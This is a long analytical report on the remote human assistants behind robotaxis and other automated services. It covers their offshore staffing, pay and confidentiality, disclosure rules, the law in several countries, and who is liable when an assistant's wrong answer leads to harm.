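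Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that about 60 people did this work, each watching up to 50 robots, and that the robots needed human help about 4% of the time. If each of 50 robots needed help for 4% of its working time, two would need it at any given moment on average, and one person can't operate both at once. The 4% may refer to tasks instead of time, or an operator may watch 50 robots only when they are quiet. If the 60 people worked 40-hour weeks, about 14 could be on duty at once around the clock. With one robot in each of 300 shops, each person on duty would watch about 21 robots, which is more manageable.

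Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that the operators are training the AI systems meant to replace them. Similarly, Motional told Senator Markey that paths reviewed by its remote staff can become training data and reduce the need for help. Remote assistants are therefore partly data labellers, and a wrong answer could introduce errors into the next version of the software as well as misdirect the car being assisted.

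The same kind of work exists in China. At IO-AI Tech, near Shenzhen, workers use headsets and handheld controllers to operate humanoid robots for factories and shops, according to the opening of a visitor's account in the University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*.

These jobs show that a company can run machines from another country every day, including by direct control, but they are weak evidence that it could safely do the same with cars. A stockroom robot that drops a can has time to pick it up again, and probably nobody is in its way. Rest of World's figures also don't measure how often the operators themselves make mistakes.

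### Pay, contracts and confidentiality

No robotaxi company has published what its remote assistants earn. Markey didn't ask about wages or staff turnover, and none of the seven companies volunteered the information. After the Senate hearing, CleanTechnica (2026) noted that Waymo had not said whether its staff in the Philippines were employees or contractors, and that public records showed no local Waymo company. In its letter 11 days later, Waymo confirmed that it used vendors but didn't name them.

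CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) says that the staff of Waymo's contractor include people with backgrounds in mapping, automotive systems and driver-assistance technology. But this claim comes from unnamed sources connected with the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association, which has an interest in promoting its members. Waymo's list of requirements for its Philippine staff doesn't include any such experience.

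For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed one of the workers who clean and move Waymo's cars at its depots. According to Jalopnik's summary of the interview, *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, these workers in the San Francisco Bay Area get their jobs through the transport contractor Transdev, have only a week's training, and learn which depot they will be working at two hours before a shift. One person's account can't establish how Waymo treats all its depot workers, and it provides no evidence about the pay or training of remote assistants, who do a different job.

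The handler also believed that nobody really reviewed recordings of passengers' bad behaviour, because doing so brought no professional benefit. If that is right, it shows how a company can record everything with cameras and logs and still miss a problem that nobody has a reason to look for.

As many as 12,000 people may rate Google's AI products, spread across seven to ten contracting companies, according to an estimate by an organiser who works with them, reported in The Nation (2025). One of these companies, GlobalLogic, which is owned by the Japanese company Hitachi, faces allegations that it gradually replaced experienced raters with lower-paid workers after staff demanded better pay and conditions, according to Outlook Business. If true, this may have reduced the quality of the ratings, because the new staff would have had to learn judgements that the experienced raters could already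 make. But the Outlook Business report doesn't compare the two groups' accuracy.

Other contractors paid even less. Some of the people rating answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, earned as little as $14 an hour and worked at great speed, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

| Work | Employer | Reported pay | Source |
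|---|---|---|---|
| Operating shop robots from Manila | Astro Robotics | $250–315 a month | Outsource Accelerator |
| Handling Waymo's cars at Bay Area depots | Contractor, through Transdev | $29 an hour | Jalopnik |
| Expert rating of Google's AI answers | GlobalLogic | $28–32 an hour at first | Outlook Business |
| Rating Bard's answers | Appen and Accenture | As little as $14 an hour | Popular Science |
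| Remote assistance for driverless vehicles | Seven companies and Waymo's vendors | Not published | Letters to Markey |

A full-time depot handler earns about $5,000 a month, or 16 to 20 times as much as a robot operator in Manila, before adjusting for the cost of living. Waymo's Philippine assistants may well earn more than the robot operators, since they need good English and a clean driving record for five years. Low wages could also improve safety by making spare staff affordable. Filling another 35 posts around the clock would take about 147 people. Paying them three times the top rate for robot operators would cost roughly $140,000 a month, which is little for a company with thousands of robotaxis. It is unknown whether Waymo uses the savings this way.

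Confidentiality rules help to explain why so little is known. Zoox's remote staff have a duty of confidentiality, which the company says protects privacy and security. That is reasonable for people who handle video from the street, but a rule against discussing working conditions is much harder to justify. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a complaint alleging that Hitachi illegally restricted a group of Google's AI contract staff from discussing their pay and fired one of them. There is no evidence of similar rules at Waymo's vendors, but workers who fear dismissal for talking about pay will probably also hesitate to report that their targets leave too little time to look at the video.

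Waymo doesn't say in its letter whether its vendors' staff have the protection against retaliation that Aurora promises its own employees, or whether they can report a problem directly to Waymo.

### Human work sold as automation

TechSpot (2026) describes two companies that presented services as automatic when people in other countries did much of the work. Presto Automation sold restaurants a supposedly autonomous system for taking drive-through orders, but remote workers in the Philippines oversaw most of them. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, which let customers leave without going to a till, relied on monitoring by workers in India.

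The team that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues watched provided the same kind of service as the staff behind Amazon's Just Walk Out. The researchers concealed the client's identity, so their findings can't be treated as evidence about Amazon, but they do show that such a service can be partly automatic and partly done by people. The shops' software identified customers and drew up bills, and people stepped in when it failed. Whether such a service should be called automatic depends on how often people step in. You can't work that out from the number of staff, because a hundred people might be checking one bill in ten or one in a thousand.

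The main consequence for customers is that they don't know whom to hold responsible. Someone who gets a wrong bill may assume that a sensor failed, when in fact a tired annotator misread a blurry video at 4 in the morning. The shop can refund the money without explaining the mistake.

Waymo is a less clear-cut case. In 2024 it published an explanation of remote assistance, with videos, so it hasn't hidden that people help its cars. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says the industry's reliance on remote workers was largely unknown to the public before the office's investigation.

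Critics can also overstate what remote staff do. TechSpot originally reported that Waymo's cars switched control to remote drivers in unusual situations, then corrected this after Waymo explained that its staff only provide information. As long as companies keep their intervention rates secret, the public has little basis for judging whether either side is exaggerating.

### How far the comparison holds

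Remote assistance differs from moderation and labelling mainly in that a mistake can cause physical harm before anyone can correct it. A platform can restore a post that a moderator wrongly removed, and a shop can refund an overcharged customer. But if an assistant wrongly tells a car that a school bus has its signals off, the car may pass the bus before anyone can review the answer. A labeller's mistake can also lead to physical harm if a car learns from it to misread a sign, but developers have time to find the mistake first.

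When a scene is live, a good answer must also be timely. Annotators who correct bills can replay the video and ask a colleague while the customer walks away. A remote assistant can replay it too, but traffic keeps moving, so an answer that was right ten seconds ago may be wrong by the time the car acts on it. Because time pressure is part of the assistant's job, a company that measures handling time isn't necessarily being careless. But it is difficult to discourage needless delay without encouraging people to guess.

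In some ways, robotaxi companies have better safeguards than the labelling centres. Waymo, for example, has certificates for each type of request. The ADS can also reject a bad path, whereas the shop software relied on an annotator because it couldn't complete the bill. But the ADS provides the least protection when an assistant supplies a fact, which is the judgement most like labelling.

Annotators and remote assistants probably also work at different paces. One team leader in India told annotators they had to complete at least 25 items an hour before they could go to lunch. Remote assistants may wait several minutes for a request on a quiet night and then get many at once. Studies of annotators are therefore more informative about repetitive work than about boredom or sudden surges in requests.

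The effect of scoring carries over best. A person who risks losing a certificate, a shift or a job over a disputed answer has the same reason to play safe whether the picture shows groceries or cones. Measured rates of error and illness carry over much less well, because they depend on the material and the task.

### What a duty to publish staffing would reveal

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a report twice a year on how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language. The report must also describe the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise, and the training and support they receive. The European Commission has since introduced a common template so that readers can compare companies' figures.

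A similar rule for driverless vehicles would make the seven companies answer several of the questions they avoided. Each would have to state its total number of remote staff. None gave Markey this number, though Waymo said roughly how many were on duty at any given time. Reports every six months would also show whether staffing had kept up with growth, which Waymo's single figure from February 2026 can't show. A common template would deal with May Mobility's objection that companies' figures aren't comparable.

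The breakdown by language is the most useful part of the European rule, because a platform may have thousands of moderators but almost none who understand Maltese, and a single total would not show this. For driverless vehicles, the equivalent would be the number of assistants trained in the rules of each state or city. A company would also have to report how many were on duty at the busiest and quietest hours, because a workforce of 300 may have only 70 people working at a given time.

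Descriptions of training would probably be less useful. Nuro told Markey that its remote staff go through "structured qualification programs", and a company could satisfy a vaguely worded law with the same phrase. Hours of supervised practice and the share of trainees who fail would be much harder to misrepresent. The European rule also doesn't require platforms to publish wages, turnover or the time moderators have for each item, so a law that copied it directly would leave out most of the conditions that field researchers have examined.

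The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for their automated tools, but not for their human moderators. Platforms must also publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints, which gives a rough idea of how often people and software make mistakes. Driverless vehicles have no comparable source of complaints, because a pedestrian rarely knows that a remote assistant has helped a vehicle interpret the road in front of them.

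A law for driverless vehicles would therefore have to make companies report human error rates directly. Companies could use gold tasks, which have known correct answers, to measure how often each site gets an answer wrong, and publish the results along with the number of tests. They would need to report error rates separately for cases in which the software suggested the wrong answer. An outside body would have to choose at least some of the test scenes, because a company could otherwise reach 99.5% accuracy by testing its staff on easy ones.

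## What the law requires of remote staff, and who answers for their errors

The United States has no general federal rule on who may work as a remote assistant. Federal law regulates vehicle design and the states license drivers, but neither body of law fits a person who advises a car remotely well. The most detailed American terms for remote assistants apply to a single company.

### The federal conditions on Zoox

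Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and doesn't meet federal safety standards written for human drivers, so the company needs an exemption to use it on public roads. In August 2025, NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the cars without charging fares, subject to 28 conditions (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox had to employ its remote assistants itself, train them for emergencies and monitor their performance regularly. It could use remote driving only to recover or reposition a car, or for other short operations in the field.

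Zoox's cars could run only while a trained assistant was on duty, "attentive and prepared" to make each one stop, stay stopped or pull over. This is the closest any American rule comes to requiring oversight, because the assistant must be able to stop a car that hasn't sent a request for help. But an assistant can be ready to stop a car without watching it closely enough to know when to do so. The published letter gives no staffing ratio, so one attentive person might have satisfied the condition for all 50 cars that Zoox could run at first. NHTSA blacked out one condition completely and parts of several others, so there may be a ratio that the public can't see.

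Zoox also had to send NHTSA a monthly description of every unplanned input from a person, even a simple confirmation, along with the miles each car had driven. NHTSA could use these reports to calculate how often Zoox's cars got human help per mile, a figure all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey. Zoox had five working days to report any car that stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and couldn't proceed without outside help. The same condition would probably have required Waymo to report most of its long stoppages in the San Francisco power cut.

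That permission was due to end on 4 August 2026. A few days earlier, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight safety standards until 31 July 2028 so it could run a commercial service. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, and all its remote operators must be in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). Trained remote assistants must also be available at all times, and NHTSA can order every vehicle off the road if it finds an imminent safety risk, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* by the law firm Baker Donelson. The firm's examples of what Zoox must report each month don't include remote inputs, so it is unclear whether NHTSA still collects them.

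Losing the exemption would be a much stronger sanction than a fine, because Zoox's whole service depends on it. The location rule probably changes very little, because Zoox had already told Markey that all its remote staff were in the United States. Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with staff overseas, uses cars with conventional controls and doesn't need this kind of exemption.

### California and Texas

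California requires companies to have a person answer calls from the police and fire service about autonomous vehicles within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the car or have it move as an official directs, and must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody could have situational awareness, in the psychologists' sense, of a fleet of hundreds, given that participants in the Coventry experiment monitored best with five to seven cars. The legislature probably meant a map showing where the vehicles are and whether they have stopped.

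SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle. It sets neither requirement for remote assistants. In the law's opening findings, the legislature declared that people "providing remote input" must be in the country to avoid longer delays, but the section that creates the duty mentions only remote drivers. Waymo's Philippine staff could therefore continue to advise cars in California, as long as their work doesn't count as driving.

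The law also sets no staffing ratio, although GovBuddy's summary of it still describes a minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles. Companies must have enough staff to "immediately respond" to every request for help, except during a wider telecommunications failure they can't control. Leaving out a ratio is sensible because the right one depends on how often the vehicles need help. But no pool of workers can guarantee that nobody will ever wait, so someone will have to decide how many seconds "immediately" allows, though Waymo's backlog in December 2025 would have been hard to defend under almost any definition.

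The fines in the law are for other failures. A court can fine a company up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a technician to a stranded car as the law requires, or fails in related duties during a fleetwide breakdown. The fine is up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. A company with too few remote assistants instead risks being unable to renew or expand its robotaxi permit, because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can't do either unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on emergency calls and remote staffing. Being refused could be costly for a growing company, but the company itself makes the certification.

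State senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the law, presented it mainly as a measure for first responders. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, he said first responders needed someone who could act, "not a corporate voicemail". This helps explain why the law contains much more about stranded cars than about wrong answers.

Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless fleets in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked first responders, and mentions licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. These duties fall on companies, and the underlying statute, passed in 2025, doesn't require remote assistants to hold a licence or work in a particular place, or set a staffing ratio for them. A 2017 Texas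 law matters more when an assistant makes a mistake. It made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, whether or not anyone is on board.

### Rules in Britain, Germany, Japan and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility to organisations. The company that puts a self-driving vehicle forward for approval answers for how it drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. Regulations under the Act will set detailed requirements for operators, including those that affect their remote staff. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow passenger pilots under a separate permit scheme before then.

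Under the Act, a vehicle is travelling autonomously only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". If a company gave each car a remote operator who watched the road and was ready to brake, the cars would no longer count as self-driving. This definition is logical, but it means that the approval of self-driving vehicles can't rest on the kind of human oversight that would catch errors the vehicle hasn't detected.

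In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. It also advised that remote drivers should not be guilty of offences caused by things beyond their control, such as a lost connection. This advice did not itself change the law.

Germany has the most specific rules on qualifications. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor. This person assesses manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, approves them if they are safe, and switches the vehicle off when necessary, but does not have to watch continuously. A 2022 regulation requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. This is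 probably why the German Aerospace Center tested its workstation on engineers. An engineering degree may help someone understand a sensor failure, but it seems much less useful for deciding whether a car can drive through a puddle.

Germany covers remote drivers in a separate regulation, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. Legally, the person at the remote controls is the driver and has a driver's duties. The division resembles SAE's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, but unlike SAE's definitions, it has legal consequences.

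Since April 2023, Japan has required the operator of a driverless service to have a permit from the local public safety commission. The operator must appoint a supervisor to monitor the vehicles, either remotely or on board, and must be able to send someone to the scene of an accident.

China's transport ministry is the only one of these authorities to have published a staffing ratio. Its trial guide of December 2023 lets fully driverless taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty if all of them were running, instead of about 70. Compliance with the ratio is easy to check, but the ratio doesn't follow from any published evidence about safety. In the Coventry experiment, people watching only three cars tended to micromanage them.

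| Rules | Who may do the work | Staffing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox's federal exemption, July 2026 | Trained assistants in the United States | Assistants available at all times | Monthly reports; crash data and video |
| California from July 2028 | Remote drivers in the United States with a licence valid in California | Immediate response to every request | Incident records to the state each quarter; published summaries |
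| Texas | No rule for assistants in the statute | No ratio in the statute | Recording device in the vehicle |
| Britain, once licensing begins | Regulations to decide | Regulations to decide | Duties to share safety information |
| Germany, technical supervisors | Technical qualification, driving licence, manufacturer's training | No fixed ratio | Stored data on each intervention |
| Japan | Supervisor appointed by the permit holder | Monitoring throughout the service | Recording device in the vehicle |
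| China's trial guide | Trained remote safety officers | At least one for every three driverless taxis | Vehicle data from before a crash |

Where these authorities have set qualifications or staffing levels, the rules cover what a company has in place before anything goes wrong. None sets a maximum error rate for remote staff or requires companies to test them on cases where the software is wrong. A company can therefore meet every applicable rule without knowing how often its remote staff give the right answer.

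### Proposals that are not yet law

The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill about trucks, is the closest Congress has come to regulating remote staff. The House transport committee passed it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, only the committee had voted, not the whole House. The bill would require anyone who drives a truck remotely, or performs part of the driving task as a remote assistant, to be qualified and licensed to operate commercial vehicles. A new committee would advise on how many trucks one person could safely be responsible for.

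The bill would also count the time these people spend monitoring an automated truck as driving time. Federal rules let a driver carrying goods drive at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, so Aurora's 12-hour shifts would be too long if its staff monitored trucks throughout. But Aurora says its staff only give information and advice. If that isn't part of the driving task, the limit might not apply to them, even though they could be just as tired as the people it covers.

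The location requirement seems broader. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes the bill as requiring "all remote assistants", as well as remote drivers and dispatchers, to be in the United States or its territories. The requirement would apply to trucks in interstate commerce, so it wouldn't affect Waymo's robotaxis.

Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could cancel California's new rule on remote drivers before that rule takes effect. Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that efforts in Congress to update the law appeared to have stalled.

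On 31 March 2026 Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote assistance. He acknowledged that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but argued that they could introduce new risks without proper safeguards. His office also announced that he would soon introduce a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. By early December there was no public sign that NHTSA had opened such an investigation or that Markey had introduced the bill.

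Senator Markey introduced a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, in January 2026, before he wrote to the companies. It would require them to report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Those figures would have shown the scale of the San Francisco stoppages, but they would not show when remote staff gave a wrong answer that caused no harm.

NHTSA may still write its own rules. Carrier Management reports that its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the country's first federal standards for automated driving to be ready before President Trump leaves office. Baker Donelson notes that the reports from Zoox are meant partly to provide data for a national standard. If NHTSA still collects data on remote inputs, it will have figures from one company when it decides what to require of the others.

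### Who can be answerable

Four parties could be held responsible for a remote assistant's mistake, and each controls something different. The assistant answers the vehicle's question. A staffing vendor, if there is one, hires and supervises the assistant. The fleet operator decides how many people are on duty, how long they work and which vehicles are on the road. The ADS developer designs the question and the screen, and decides what the vehicle does with the answer. Waymo is both fleet operator and developer. Where a developer supplies its system to another company's fleet, the two could dispute whether the operator's training or the developer's screen was to blame.

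Courts can hold more than one of these parties liable. An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee causes through carelessness at work, so an injured person has little reason to sue an assistant who earns an ordinary wage. If a vendor employs the assistant, a court may have to decide which company controlled the work. Waymo sets the training, tools and scoring for its vendors' staff, so an injured person would have a good argument that Waymo shares responsibility with the vendor. A contract between the two companies may determine which one ultimately pays, but it can't by itself prevent the injured person from suing the other.

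### One wrong answer in three jurisdictions

Suppose, as happened in Austin, that a stopped robotaxi sends a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus has its signals on, and the assistant wrongly answers "No". The car then drives past the bus. The legal consequences depend heavily on where this happens and whether the car hits a child.

In Texas, passing a stopped school bus carries a fine of $500 to $1,250 for a first offence. Because the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator, the company pays the fine, and the remote assistant doesn't commit the offence by answering the car's question. If the car injured a child, the family could sue the company for careless training or supervision. The family could also argue that the product was defective because the software acted on a fact it couldn't check.

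In a negligence case about the assistant, the jury would ask what a reasonably careful person would have done with that video. In a product case, the family would probably need engineers to show that a safer design was practical, such as holding the car until the stop arms folded. The 2017 law doesn't settle which approach is right, because it identifies the operator for traffic offences, not for compensation. It is also unsettled whether an assistant who supplies a decisive fact could ever count as a driver. Koopman thinks a single input can be enough, while the companies say only the ADS drives.

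If a child died, a prosecutor could consider charging the assistant with criminally negligent homicide, but would have to prove a gross departure from ordinary care. Misjudging one video would probably not be enough. Texas can prosecute someone outside the state for a death that happens in Texas, and the United States has an extradition treaty with the Philippines, so an assistant in Manila is not completely beyond the reach of American law, though the political argument sometimes implies otherwise. But extradition is slow and limited to serious offences, and the police couldn't use it to find out that day whether the assistant had been drinking.

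Britain has no equivalent law on passing school buses, so the closest case is a car that ignores a school crossing patrol's stop sign. Once the new scheme is in force, the regulator could fine the companies and require them to correct the problem. It could act against the licensed operator if the assistant was badly trained, against the company responsible for the vehicle's driving if the software mishandled the assistant's answer, or against both. An injured child wouldn't have to wait for the regulator's decision, because a 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

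If a remote assistant's answer to a car's question caused an accident, a British insurer might argue that the car was not driving itself. That argument looks weak, because an assistant who answers one question isn't controlling the car or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. It would be much stronger if the assistant had prompted the car to creep forward. Courts have yet to decide where assistance ends and control or monitoring begins.

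German drivers may pass a school bus that has stopped with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. A technical supervisor who wrongly said the lights were off could therefore cause an autonomous car to pass too fast. Compensation for injuries is relatively straightforward, because the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable even if nobody was careless and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

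Germany differs because its criminal law applies to people and not to companies, though authorities can impose administrative fines on a company. If a child was injured, a prosecutor could charge only a person, such as the supervisor, the manager who set the staffing or an engineer who designed the screen. The supervisor's part would be the easiest to prove, because the keeper must store data on the intervention. In all three countries a company or its insurer would probably pay the family, so the greater risk for the assistant is being the only person punished.

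### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, confusing automation contributed to the operators' mistakes, but public accounts focused on the operators.

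In the best-known road case about an overseer's responsibility, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the car rather than remote. She was the safety driver of an Uber test vehicle that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. Police said it was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she had only been listening to it.

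The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at a little over 40 mph, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had designed the system to rely on the safety driver for emergency braking, disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB attributed the crash to Vasquez's failure to watch the road, but said that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed.

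In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

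The case fits Elish's idea very well in one respect, which is that the blame fell on the operator. Several decisions at Uber had made the crash more likely, but the criminal courts punished only Vasquez, who was behind the wheel. Elish's idea that the operator has little control fits less well, because Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear duty to watch the road. She was distracted for long enough that an attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg and slowed down. It is harder to say how much control she had in practice, because people watch automation less carefully when it nearly always works. Uber knew enough about that danger to have guarded against it. I think her conviction was defensible, but Uber's escape from prosecution is much harder to justify.

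A remote assistant usually has much less control than Vasquez did. In most of the school bus violations that Waymo explained in its recall filing, the software drove on without contacting an assistant, so it would have made no sense to blame one. In Austin, however, the car did send an assistant a question, and a correct answer would have kept the car stopped. The assistant controlled that decision, but not the wording of the question, the quality of the picture or what the car would do after a "No".

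Safety investigators can judge such cases with the substitution test, in which they ask whether a competent colleague with the same training, screen and time would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing the assistant would achieve little, because the next one would do the same. Waymo could run this test cheaply by showing the Austin recording and the original question to 50 assistants who hadn't seen them. If 15 of them also answered "No", the company would need a better question or screen. If all 50 said "Yes", it would have reason to examine the assistant's conduct that morning more closely.

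The opposite danger is that nobody is held responsible, because the company says the remote assistant only advised and the software only acted on that advice. Texas's rule prevents this for traffic offences by naming one responsible party in advance, and Britain's Act aims to do the same more generally.

### The case for punishing individuals

There are still good reasons to keep some personal sanctions. Better software may not prevent an assistant from coming to work drunk, letting a friend use their login or approving requests without looking at them. The assistant may be the only person who knows about it at the time, and the threat of a fine against a distant company may not deter them. Dismissal is a serious punishment, but a dismissed worker can apply to a rival the next day. A licence or a public register could stop that, as an air traffic controller's licence does.

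Managers can deserve punishment more than assistants do. A manager who ignores repeated warnings about fatigue, or rewards speed so heavily that nobody assesses the scene, has more control over the error rate than any single worker. Britain's Act reflects this in one respect. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. The manager whom the company has nominated to take responsibility for that information, and who has the power to do so, can also be guilty.

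But the threat of prosecution for honest mistakes, like Waymo's decertification rule, gives workers a reason to keep quiet about them. A fair rule would protect people who promptly report their own ordinary mistakes, but not people who were drunk, acted deliberately or tried to conceal what they had done. Aurora's promise not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns is a start, but none of the American rules described here specifically gives remote staff that protection.

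Even heavy fines do little if mistakes are rarely discovered. Suppose an assistant wrongly answers one school bus question in 1,000, and the authorities discover one wrong answer in 1,000. With a maximum Texas fine of $1,250, a company would expect each wrong answer to cost it at most $1.25. Paying a second assistant $20 an hour to spend 30 seconds checking every school bus question would cost about $167 per mistake prevented. The authorities would have to discover about 13% of mistakes before the fine alone made the check worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the cost of hitting a child, which would probably be far greater, but a company that thinks such a crash very unlikely may ignore it as well.

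### What logs, investigators and public figures add

A log identifies who answered, when, and what the vehicle did next. It also protects the assistant, since it can show that the question arrived late or the video was frozen. To do this, it must include what was on the assistant's screen. NHTSA's 2025 conditions for Zoox required the company to keep video of every reportable event, from the front and rear of the car, for at least four months. The resolution could be as low as 640 by 480 pixels, which might not show whether a distant bus's lights were flashing. Video from the car also can't show which camera the assistant was looking at or how the software worded the question.

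When a supervisor intervenes, German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data such as the vehicle's position, the instructions it received from outside and the quality of the network connection, and the authorities can demand these data. Such data would answer some of the questions Markey's office asked about Austin, such as whether the connection was slow. But a company that holds the only copy can read it selectively, so logs are of limited use unless somebody outside the company has the right to see them.

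Independent investigators can do this, and can also interview staff and examine the company's earlier decisions. The public knows the wording of the Austin question because the NTSB published it. The NTSB looks for causes and does not decide who is legally liable. American law keeps its conclusions about probable cause out of civil trials. Britain's Act similarly provides for inspectors whose purpose isn't to establish blame. Separating investigation from blame encourages people to speak openly, but it also means a company can receive severe criticism without punishment, as Uber did after Tempe. Full investigations take a year or more, and no agency could investigate every wrong answer.

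Public reporting covers the many events that nobody investigates. From July 2028, California will publish quarterly summaries for each company, based on records of how quickly its technicians arrived and how it responded to crashes, obstructions and fleetwide failures. Cities will be able to see whether one company's cars cause far more trouble than another's. But the law doesn't require companies to report how many requests their assistants answered or how many answers were wrong. An incident like Austin's would not appear in those figures unless it led to something like a crash or an obstruction.

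Companies also have to report honestly. When Cruise reported its 2023 San Francisco crash to NHTSA, it left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Regulators could compare Cruise's report with video of the crash. A remote assistant's wrong answer usually has no victim or outside witness to prompt such a comparison, so a regulator would need to check a random sample of logs against what the companies report.
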